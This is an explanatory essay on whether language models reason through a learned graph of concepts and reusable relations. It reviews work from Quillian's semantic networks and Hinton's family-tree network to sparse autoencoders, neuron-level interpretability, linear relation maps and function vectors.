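# Do language models reason with a graph of learned concepts that carries lessons from one event to another?

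## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Language models solve problems that nobody wrote rules for, and researchers disagree about how they do it. One view, which psychologists first held about people, is that models reason by moving through a large learned network of concepts and relations. A concept is a category, thing, property or idea that a model can represent and use across many texts. A relation is a named connection between concepts, such as "capital of" or "causes". On this view, a lesson from one event can help with a quite different event because the same relations occur in both.

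Take a carmaker that hides a fault in its brakes. A journalist reveals it, and buyers stop trusting the firm. Some time later a clinic finds errors in its blood tests and considers hiding them. Brakes and blood tests have almost nothing in common, but write the two events as relations and they line up:

| The carmaker (what happened) | The clinic (what may happen) |
|---|---|
| HIDE (carmaker, brake fault) | HIDE (clinic, test errors) |
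| REVEAL (journalist, "the carmaker hid the fault") | REVEAL (someone, "the clinic hid the errors") |
| STOP TRUSTING (buyers, carmaker) | STOP TRUSTING (patients, clinic) |
| CAUSE ("the journalist revealed it", "buyers stopped trusting the carmaker") | CAUSE ("someone revealed it", "patients stopped trusting the clinic") |

Only the top line of the clinic's column comes from the clinic's own case, and it describes something the clinic still only plans to do. The rest comes from the carmaker's column, with the clinic replacing the carmaker and patients replacing buyers. Nobody fills the journalist's role yet, though a nurse or an auditor could. The detail about brakes is dropped, but the warning carries over that patients will stop trusting the clinic if the hiding is discovered.

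CAUSE, in the bottom line of the table, connects whole statements, while HIDE and STOP TRUSTING connect things. Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which explains analogy as the matching of relations, calls CAUSE a second-order relation for this reason. The distinction matters because the simplest kind of concept graph, a network with concepts as nodes and relations as edges, records only pairs. It could have an edge labeled "causes" from "exposure" to "distrust", and that edge would be true enough, but it would not show whether buyers come to distrust the carmaker or the journalist. Keeping track of who fills which role is called binding, and pairs alone do not provide it.

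The usual solution is to let a whole statement be a node. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* describes human memory this way. The statement "The canary is a yellow bird" has its own node, linked to its parts, and shares the part "yellow" with a statement about lemons. Such a graph can hold the carmaker's story, but it is much more complicated than the dots and arrows that the phrase "concept graph" suggests.

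### Four claims and three graphs

Nobody seems to have stated the whole view in one place. It combines at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

1. Models have separate concepts. Something inside the model stands for trust, say, whether the text is about cars or clinics.
2. Models store relations in a reusable form, so that the same "causes" serves in both stories.
3. Reasoning is movement along relations, one hop at a time, where a hop is a single step along a single relation.
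4. Learning from one event reaches another through the relations that they share.

Some of these can be true without the others. A model could have a concept of trust and still learn about each firm from scratch, or know thousands of causes and effects and never chain two of them. If training a model on the carmaker's story led it to give the clinic better advice, that would be transfer, which means doing better on one case because of what was learned from a different one. But the model might only have become warier of companies in general, or learned to recommend honesty whenever a question seems to be testing its ethics. To support the view, an experiment has to show that the shared relations caused the improvement, which is much harder than showing that there was one.

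The word "graph" is confusing because people use it for three different things. One is the graph formed by facts in the world and in the text that describes it. For example, Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, and these facts are linked through Texas whatever a model does with them. A student who memorized them as two unconnected sentences would know facts that form a graph without having a graph in mind.

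There may also be a graph inside the network. This would require separate internal representations of Dallas and Texas, and a computation that goes from the first to the second before reaching Austin. Only measurements inside the model can settle this.

When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", a reader can draw the sentence as a graph of nodes and arrows, but this graph describes only the text. The model's computation may have gone through the same steps, or it may have reached Austin some other way and produced the explanation as well. People who argue loosely about machine reasoning often present evidence for a graph in the text as evidence for a graph in the computation, or the reverse.

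### Networks that people built by hand

The idea of reasoning over a network of concepts goes back to the early days of computing. Ross Quillian's *Semantic Memory* (1966) proposed a computer model of how a person's memory might organise the meanings of words. Each meaning of a word had its own node, linked to a small cluster of nodes that spelled out its dictionary definition. Each node in the cluster stood for a word in the definition and pointed to that word's own node. Following the pointers from "machine" leads to "typewriter", and eventually to the stop that keeps a typewriter's carriage from flying off.

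The links in Quillian's model were labeled by type. Psychologists of the time mostly worked with plain associations, in which one idea simply calls up another, but Quillian found over years of encoding English that these were too limited. The model had links for class membership and modification, among others, and the set of relations was open-ended because any node could serve as the relation between two others.

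Given two words, the program searched outward from each in turn and left a tag on every node it reached. When one search reached a node tagged by the other, the program had found a connection. It found two between "plant" and "live". The first, that a plant is a live structure, lay within the definition of "plant". The second ran from that definition into the definition of "food": a plant gets food from the air, and a being has to take in food to keep living. Nobody had entered the second connection, so Quillian argued that the program had inferred it. Similarly, a machine told that A is greater than B and B is greater than C is only retrieving when it answers that A is greater than B, but makes an inference if it adds that A is greater than C. Quillian estimated that in a complete memory where every node led to three others, each word would have more than 88,000 paths of up to ten nodes.

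So the theory that reasoning moves along relations already existed in 1966, and it already had a weakness, which is that only some relations can be chained. If A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C, but the mother of my mother is not my mother. A path through a network therefore yields a sound conclusion only if something in the system also limits each relation to the inferences it allows.

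Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus (1975) extended the scheme into a theory of how people process meaning, known as spreading activation, and gave the links different strengths. *Spreading activation in nonverbal memory networks* illustrates the theory with "raspberry", which has a strong link to "blackberry" and a weaker one to "orange". Thinking of raspberries activates their node, and some of that activation passes to neighbouring nodes and then to their neighbours. This accounts for priming, the finding that people respond faster to a word after meeting a related one. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) says spreading activation is still the dominant cognitive model of memory for meanings, but that its major gap is the lack of a mechanism for learning the network from experience. A trained adult with a dictionary built most of Quillian's network, and Quillian wrote that the question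 of how people acquire their concepts was "finessed".

Engineers still build such networks. *SYNAPSE* (2026) describes a memory graph attached to a language-model agent, which is a model that carries out tasks over many steps. A question about "that guy from the ski trip" activates the matching nodes, and activation spreads to related memories. Programmers designed this graph as a store separate from the model. It may well make the agent more useful, but it is not evidence that a model forms its own graph during training.

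### A network that learned two family trees

Twenty years after Quillian's report, Geoffrey Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) described a small neural network that learned its concepts from a list of facts. The experiment is worth describing in full because it is the clearest early case of a lesson carrying over from one set of facts to another, and because the network has nearly all the parts of a modern language model but is small enough to take in at a glance.

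Hinton drew up two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Colin, in the youngest English generation, corresponded to Alfonso. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) gave 104 facts of the form person, relation, person. The network received the first person and the relation, and had to output the second person, or all of them if there were several, as with Colin's two aunts.

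The network had five layers of simple units. The bottom layer had 24 units for the people and 12 for the relations, and each fact switched on exactly one unit in each group. The input was deliberately designed to leave out any similarities between people, so Colin's input was no more like his sister Charlotte's than like any of the Italians'. The second layer had six units for the person and six for the relation. The third layer had twelve units, the fourth had six, and the top layer had 24 output units, one for each possible answer.

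Every unit has an activity level, now usually called its activation. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the lower unit's activation raises or lowers the upper unit's. To find a unit's activation, the network multiplies the activation of each unit below by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. It then converts this sum, x, to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Doing this for each layer from bottom to top is called a forward pass. The activations change with every question, but only training changes the weights.

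Training began with small random weights, so the first answers were nonsense. Hinton's program measured the error as the squared difference between each output and the right answer. It then worked backward through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusted every weight in the direction that reduced the error. Developers still use this procedure, called back-propagation, to train language models. After the program had gone through 100 of the 104 facts 1,500 times, the network got all 100 right.

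Hinton pointed out that a network with enough weights can memorise 100 facts, so the more interesting test was the four facts left out of training. He trained the network twice, from different random starting weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other.

Simple association could not have produced those answers. In training, the first person in each held-out fact had never appeared with the right answer but had appeared with other people, so a learner that relied on which names occur together would have favored wrong answers. Hinton found the explanation in the six units that received the first person as input. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, with a middling activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The data contained only names and relations, and the network learned these distinctions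 because they made the facts easier to predict. No unit encoded a person's sex, which puzzled Hinton at first. But each of the twelve relations already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the network didn't need to encode it.

Most of the six units ignored nationality, which linked the two family trees. Colin and Alfonso produced nearly the same pattern of activation, apart from the unit for nationality. If training has adjusted the weights so that Alfonso plus "aunt" leads to the right Italians, Colin plus "aunt" uses most of the same weights. They already lead to the right place in the tree, and the nationality unit only has to select the English version. Hinton called the small regularities that such weights capture micro-inferences. One might be that if the first person is old and the relation is "husband", the answer is old too. A single rule like this applies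 to many facts in both families.

In this learned system, relations are reusable and knowledge about one family shapes the answers about another. The experiment was small, with eight test answers in all. Hinton also reported no network trained on one tree alone, so the evidence that each tree helped with the other comes from inspecting the weights rather than from a direct comparison. Another sign of sharing is that in every test case the network showed a slight tendency to activate the right person's counterpart in the wrong family, a mistake that comes from the same overlap that lets lessons carry over.

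This network also has no explicit graph of concepts inside it. The family trees in its data form a graph, but between input and output the network has no single unit for Colin and no single connection for "aunt". It represents Colin as a pattern across six units and "aunt" as a pattern across six others, and the layers above combine the two patterns to produce the answer. One could equally describe this as a hop along an edge or as a calculation that gives the same results as a graph would. The network answered only one-hop questions, and none of its 104 facts resembled CAUSE, which links whole statements.

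### From family trees to language models

A language model is a far larger network that learns by the same method. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then revises those lists. One part of a layer, called attention, fetches information from earlier tokens. Another part, called the MLP, processes each token's list separately and seems to supply much of the information the model retains from training. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs again.

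Training a language model requires no list of facts. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025) that the model predicts the next token from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and that training rewards it for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Developers add other kinds of training afterwards, but most of what a model knows about the world comes from next-token prediction.

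A language model's task is harder than that of Hinton's network. Hinton supplied clean triples with the relation already marked, but a model trained on newspapers has to learn from ordinary sentences that relations such as "aunt" or "causes" exist at all. Unlike Hinton's network, a language model can also write down intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and build on them, because each token it writes becomes part of the text for the next forward pass. A model might therefore go from Dallas to Texas to Austin within a single forward pass, where the steps don't appear in the text, or by writing the steps out across many passes.

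Bricken had earlier put forward what is probably the best-known modern version of the associative view. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), he told Patel, as a "hot take", that "most intelligence is pattern matching", and that a hierarchy of associative memories can do a great deal of it. An associative memory is a store that takes a pattern as a query and returns the best match. Bricken described two uses for it. It can clean up a query, as when you recognise a friend's face through the rain. It can also return something different from the query, as with the alphabet, where A returns B, B returns C, and so on through the sequence. On Bricken's account, much of what people call intelligence comes from stacking such memories, so that simple associations between objects feed more abstract ones, such as all that a wedding ring symbolises.

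Patel raised Sherlock Holmes as an objection. Holmes sees a tattoo and something on a wall, and works out who committed the crime through a series of deductive steps that connect the clues. Patel suggested that this is more than one idea bringing another to mind, but asked whether deduction is just association at a higher level. "I think so," Bricken replied. Holmes would have learned abstract associations that map patterns onto each other, and would have a very long working memory for holding the clues. In a language model, the theory of the crime would develop from layer to layer. Early layers would gather some of the clues, and later layers could use the result to search the rest more effectively.

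This is an informed guess about mechanism, and Bricken presented it as one. It answers part of the objection, because repeated look-ups, each depending on the last, can add up to something that no single look-up contains. But the alphabet is an easy case because it has only one relation, "next letter". Colin has an aunt, an uncle and a sister, so a memory that returns whatever goes with Colin can't pick out the aunt. The query has to include the relation, as it did in Hinton's network. Quillian made this complaint about plain association in 1966. Holmes also has to know which steps are safe to take, and to drop a suspect when a clue rules the suspect out. Experiments will have to settle whether layers of association can learn that from examples, and Patel's objection stands until they do.

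A concept graph is also only one of several things such experiments might find. A model might instead rely on many narrow rules of thumb, each tied to particular wordings or situations, which together produce the right answers without any general relation behind them. Or its activations might shift continuously from layer to layer, so that "nodes" and "hops" are researchers' labels for a process with no real steps. Or it might work more like a computer program, with rules that apply to a variable such as "the one who hides something" whether its value is a carmaker, a clinic or anything else.

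## Do language models contain separate concepts?

Hinton's network represented Colin with a pattern across six units rather than a single unit. A language model is so much bigger that it could have a unit for every well-known person and place, and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, began by looking for such units. The natural candidates were neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. Some were easy to label, but others had no clear meaning. A famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to represent several unrelated concepts. It would be a poor node for a concept graph, since nobody could tell which concept its activation stood for.

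Many researchers therefore began to look for concepts in directions instead. We can picture the list of numbers that a model keeps for each token as an arrow. Two numbers give an arrow on a sheet of paper, and several thousand give an arrow in a space with several thousand dimensions, where the same geometry applies. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in this space. On this view, when a text is about Texas, the model adds an arrow in the Texas direction, and a longer one if Texas is prominent. If the text is also a complaint, the model also adds an arrow in the complaint direction. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction that they have matched to a concept.

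One practical reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions is that a single unit can detect a direction. A unit in a later layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers below it, as in Hinton's network. If we picture those numbers as an arrow of a given length, the sum is largest when the arrow points the same way as the weights.

### Fitting in more concepts than dimensions

If two features point in directions at right angles, changing one doesn't affect the reading of the other. But a space has only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, so a model with several thousand numbers per token would have room for only several thousand concepts. That seems too few for a program that can name individual streets in London. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks fit in more concepts by using directions that overlap a little, which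 is called superposition.

For example, three concepts can fit in two dimensions if Texas has the direction (1, 0), trust has (−0.5, 0.87) and bridges has (−0.5, −0.87), so that the three arrows point to the corners of a triangle. We can then read a concept from an activation by multiplying each of the activation's two numbers by the matching number in the concept's direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative sum with zero.

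| What the text is about | Activation | Texas reading | Trust reading | Bridge reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas and trust | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Texas, trust and bridges | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, the readings are perfect, because the last step replaces the trust reading of −0.5 with zero, which removes the interference. With two concepts present, each reads at half strength, and with all three, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the activation as x = Wf and the readings as ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where f lists the strengths of the concepts, the columns of W are their directions, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustment, which is zero in this example.

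The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible concepts are present at a time. Most texts meet this condition. A page about Texas, for example, involves very few of the other things in the world. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of directions almost at right angles to each other. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the width needed for a purely linear read-out grows nearly with the square of the number of features active together. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned triangles like this one in training, but the paper called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

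### Taking an activation apart

A researcher who looks inside a model sees only activations such as (0.5, 0.87) and has to work out which directions produced them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list called a dictionary. Its first layer calculates a strength for every entry. Its second layer multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results. If every direction has length 1, training adjusts both layers to minimise

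(squared error of the rebuilt activation) + λ × (sum of the strengths),

where λ is a number that sets the price of using entries. Without that price the autoencoder could use a little of everything. With it, (0.5, 0.87) might become 1 × Texas + 1 × trust, which is exact and costs 2λ.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, yet together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

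Many of the features look like concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, it was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another feature responded to a variable misspelled "rihgt" in three programming languages but did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero, so it seems to represent errors in code rather than typing mistakes.

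A feature that responds to the right texts could still be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Sparse autoencoders find some structure even in untrained networks with random weights. So Templeton and colleagues also set the strength of features by hand while the model ran. With the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the error feature turned up, it produced an error message for code that worked, and with the feature turned far down, it predicted what faulty code would have printed without the fault. A feature for addition was active on the names of functions that add numbers, even when a function did so only by calling another one. When the researchers forced this feature on for a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

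John Hewitt of Columbia University thinks researchers read too much into such results. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that pushes a model toward four different tasks, depending on how much of the direction is added. If a direction's length measured intensity, adding more should only have strengthened the same effect. Hewitt also trained two directions that each produce one behaviour, but adding them together produces an unrelated third behaviour.

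So a direction that changes a model's output isn't necessarily one of the model's own concepts. Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd effects and grants that some directions may be truly linear, so the result doesn't show that models normally use one direction for four things. Hewitt anticipates the objection that such vectors aren't "natural" and replies that nobody has defined what makes a direction natural, which is a fair challenge. But the procedure used for the bridge feature counts in its favour. Templeton and colleagues decided what the feature stood for from the texts that activated it, then tested that reading in texts where it had been inactive. A successful prediction of this kind is better evidence than an effect that a vector was optimised to produce.

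### The trouble with the list

If features are the nodes of a concept graph, it should be possible to list them, but the list depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. The smallest of the three autoencoders had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two in its place, and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting, and the method provides no criterion for when to stop enlarging the dictionary.

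The triangle shows one way this can happen. Suppose that texts about trust in Texas are common. A fourth dictionary entry pointing straight at (0.5, 0.87) would rebuild those activations with one entry at strength 1 instead of two entries at strength 1 each. The penalty falls from 2λ to λ, so training favours an entry for "trust in Texas" even if the model only adds the two separate arrows. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first. They found that entries in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of entries from a smaller one, so even the finest features are often not the smallest units of meaning.

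One feature can also absorb another. Every text about Dallas is in some sense about Texas, so a description of it could use both entries. But the dictionary can use fewer entries by building the Texas arrow into the Dallas entry and leaving the Texas entry off. It then has a feature that a researcher would label "Texas", because it responds to Houston, Austin and El Paso, but that is inactive for Dallas. A researcher checking whether a model goes from Dallas to Texas could miss the step because the Dallas entry already includes Texas.

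Dictionaries also differ from each other. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title states its finding, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. All dictionaries also leave out some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name occurred in the data. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. The model itself may also have no separate feature for some concepts. For example, it could represent New York City by combining features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

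### Back to neurons

One advantage of neurons over dictionary entries is that they are part of the model, so nobody has to choose how many there are. Researchers gave up on neurons because they seemed unreadable, but in 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a grammar task. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

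Cammarata explains the apparent muddle by suggesting that neurons develop new responses from existing ones, as a branch sprouts twigs. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responds to unrelated things. The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata says, particularly about which weak activations to count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one concept or three is partly a matter of taste. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

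Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave stronger evidence for some of this in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A second model, given short descriptions of what neurons do, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy, though, because the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random one than from a passage about Utah. The researchers also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

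A neuron affects the rest of the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the token's own list. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic therefore studied what each neuron contributes, whereas earlier work had mostly asked what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron contributes "John" in both cases.

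That gives the neuron a single meaning, but the result is slightly awkward for a theory of concepts. The two Johns share only a name, so the neuron stands for a word and not for either of them. The method may favor such findings, because Shone and Dunlap read neurons with the J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A contribution with no convenient word might be harder to see. The 1% figure also covers only two concepts at the same moment. A neuron might still add one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, which is why Cammarata counts poles.

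Most neurons may have one main job, but a graph also needs the model to keep each concept in one identifiable place. The neuron findings give less support for this. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several such readable paths, so a fact may be readable without being stored in one place. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), offers similar evidence. It tested how many neurons 23 models needed when each was allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but in the Gemma 3 family the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A graph with that many active nodes per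 token is hard to describe as a chain of ideas. However, the study measured only how many neurons matter, and its author has not yet tested the 90% claim.

The two camps may partly be describing different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that models pack concepts together in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and revises, but not in the neurons. Both kinds of unit would then be real. But in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that even perfect features would have to pass information through this crowded list. Two features that never interact in practice can therefore appear strongly connected in the weights, and a concept graph would then include an edge that the model never uses.

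### How good the nodes have to be

If claim 1 means that a model has one correct, complete list of concepts, nobody has found that list, and the dictionaries give little reason to think that a bigger dictionary will settle what belongs on it. Some versions of the graph view need such a list. Whether Dallas to Texas is a hop depends on whether Dallas and Texas are two nodes or one, and absorption can turn two nodes into one without any change in the model. Attribution graphs, which trace how features affect each other on the way to an answer, have the same problem because they depend on the units their makers choose. The problem would be worse if what looks like one concept were really several unconnected fragments, which is known as a fractured representation.

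A weaker requirement is that the nodes be good enough to predict what happens when someone changes them. A San Francisco feature can pass this test even if a larger dictionary would divide it into eleven, just as doctors could treat "the flu" before they could tell its strains apart. The bridge, error and addition features passed it. Neurons can pass too. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, although they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. However, a good label isn't enough to predict what changing a feature will do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) found that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour, so what a node does depends partly on its edges.

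A node for trust would have to be active in both the carmaker story and the clinic story, and reducing its activity would have to change the model's predictions about both buyers and patients. It need not be the only node for trust or the smallest. But the researchers would have to choose it before they saw the result, because among 34 million features, one will nearly always seem to fit.

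## Are relations stored in a form that can be reused?

A model may learn that "doctor" and "nurse" are related while learning very little about how. The two words occur in similar texts, so their activations will be similar, but the same is true of "doctor" and "patient", and of "doctor" and "hospital". Similarity is also the same in both directions, while a relation such as "works in" goes only from the doctor to the hospital. Someone who understands this relation can also apply it to a profession they have just heard of. Claim 2 is that models store relations in this reusable form. To support it, an experiment has to extract a relation from some examples and then use it to get correct answers for others.

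### From arrows to linear maps

The best-known early evidence came from word2vec, a 2013 program that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. If we treat these lists as arrows, king − man + woman lands close to queen. This suggests that the relation between a male and a female title is an arrow we can add to any male title to get the female one. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) mention in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that later work, including work by their co-author Tal Linzen, raised doubts about these results.

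Even if vector addition gives the right answers, an arrow is too simple to represent many relations. If adding an arrow v to "hot" gives "cold", then adding v to "cold" should give "hot", since each word is the other's opposite. Adding v twice would then lead back to "hot", which is possible only if v is zero. Relations that link many things to the same answer are also a problem. Miles Davis and Dizzy Gillespie both played the trumpet, but adding the same arrow to their two points can't take both to "trumpet", because it leaves them exactly as far apart as before.

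A linear map can bring points together as well as move them. If s is the activation for a musician and o is the activation for the instrument, the map has the form

o ≈ W s + b,

where W is a table of numbers that stretches, shrinks or mixes the numbers in s, and b is a fixed shift. Each relation has its own W and b. To take made-up numbers, suppose the first number in s represents the instrument and the second represents the birthplace, so that Davis is (1, 3) and Gillespie is (1, −2). If W keeps the first number and multiplies the second by zero, both men become (1, 0), and b moves that point to wherever the model represents "trumpet". A tuba player from Davis's home town, at (−1, 3), ends up somewhere else.

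Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They took s from an intermediate layer and o from the last layer, just before the model picks a token. The layers in between do a lot of non-linear computation, so one W might not have been able to approximate them. To find W, they calculated how much a tiny change to each number in s would change each number in o, and averaged the results over eight examples. They did not train a separate network to read out the answer, because such a network can learn the task itself and so overstate what the model encodes.

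Hernandez and colleagues tested the maps on 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, and scored them only on facts that GPT-J got right. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the model's own answer for most new subjects. Adding an arrow matched the model much less often. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The worst cases were mostly relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and they suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at one layer. These failures show that the model stores some of its relational knowledge in another form.

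They also used the inverse of W to change the model's answers. To make it answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they calculated how Davis's activation would have to change and then made that change. For a selection of relations, this worked about as well as replacing the whole activation with a guitarist's. In another test, they stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. In nearly 12,000 prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the activation for "England", the top answer was correct 54% of the time. The activation evidently still encoded London as the capital when the model was about to write Oslo.

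The 48% may underestimate what a linear map can recover. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained its maps on more examples and gave them a score of 1 if the right answer ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. With a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens to rank, the maps averaged 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. But these maps were trained, so they show that the information is present in linear form without showing that the model reads it that way.

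A more serious correction is that some maps are not specific to the relation they were fitted to. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps got more than 70% of another relation's answers right, where a map that encoded only its own relation should have failed. The map from a capital city to its country and the map from a food to its country both seem to extract "country of X", whatever X is. Maps for the gender associated with occupations, with university degrees and with character traits also overlapped. Some overlaps were accidents of spelling. The map for a word's first letter did well on superlatives because many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective. Christ and colleagues could compress the 47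 maps from a total of 788 million numbers to under a million, and the compressed version still outperformed maps that they had fitted separately.

A map that works for both capitals and dishes is reusable, which supports the idea of a concept graph. But "the country that goes with X" is a rather vague edge, closer to the loose association between "doctor" and "nurse". A model with only that edge might not distinguish the country that invented a dish from the one that eats most of it. In the carmaker's story, it might connect hiding a fault with losing customers without representing that hiding the fault caused the loss.

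### Moving a relation from one prompt to another

Given the list "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will usually continue with "late", although nothing in the prompt names the relation. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where the model represents this relation and tried to move it into a different prompt. They focused on attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer. GPT-J has 448 heads in total.

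For each relation, Todd and colleagues averaged each attention head's output over many prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed any relation, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. A few heads did far more than the rest to restore the right answer, and largely the same heads mattered for many relations. They call the sum of the top ten heads' average outputs a function vector.

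They then gave the model a single word with no examples, and added the function vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the layers. Across six relations, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2, a larger model with 70 billion weights. These figures include only words that the model answered correctly when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it. The vector for translating a word into French sometimes made the model continue in French.

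A function vector might only make certain words more likely. Read as a prediction, the vector for capitals favours "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test this possibility, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favour the same hundred words as the real ones. The substitute for capitals scored 58%, compared with 83% for the real vector, so a list of likely answers may account for much of the real vector's success. But the substitute for opposites scored only 5%, compared with 48%, so the real vector for opposites must contain more than a list of likely answers.

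Function vectors stop working if they are added in the late layers, which suggests that later layers have to carry out the task. A function vector is therefore more like the name of a procedure than the procedure itself, and facts such as Rome being the capital of Italy stay in the weights. This also explains how a single vector can turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", since it only has to start a computation that can do both.

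Some of these vectors can be combined, but not all combinations work well. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first country", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector should make the model output the capital of the last country, Paris. The model was right 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 32% with ten worked examples. With the same method for translating the last word into French, it was right 6% of the time, compared with 45% with examples.

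Later studies found other limits. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to be effective only at the colon where an answer is due, so a model may assemble the relation when needed rather than keep it active throughout the prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compared several ways of building the vectors, which scored only 0.27 to 0.40 on the relation between a country and its language.

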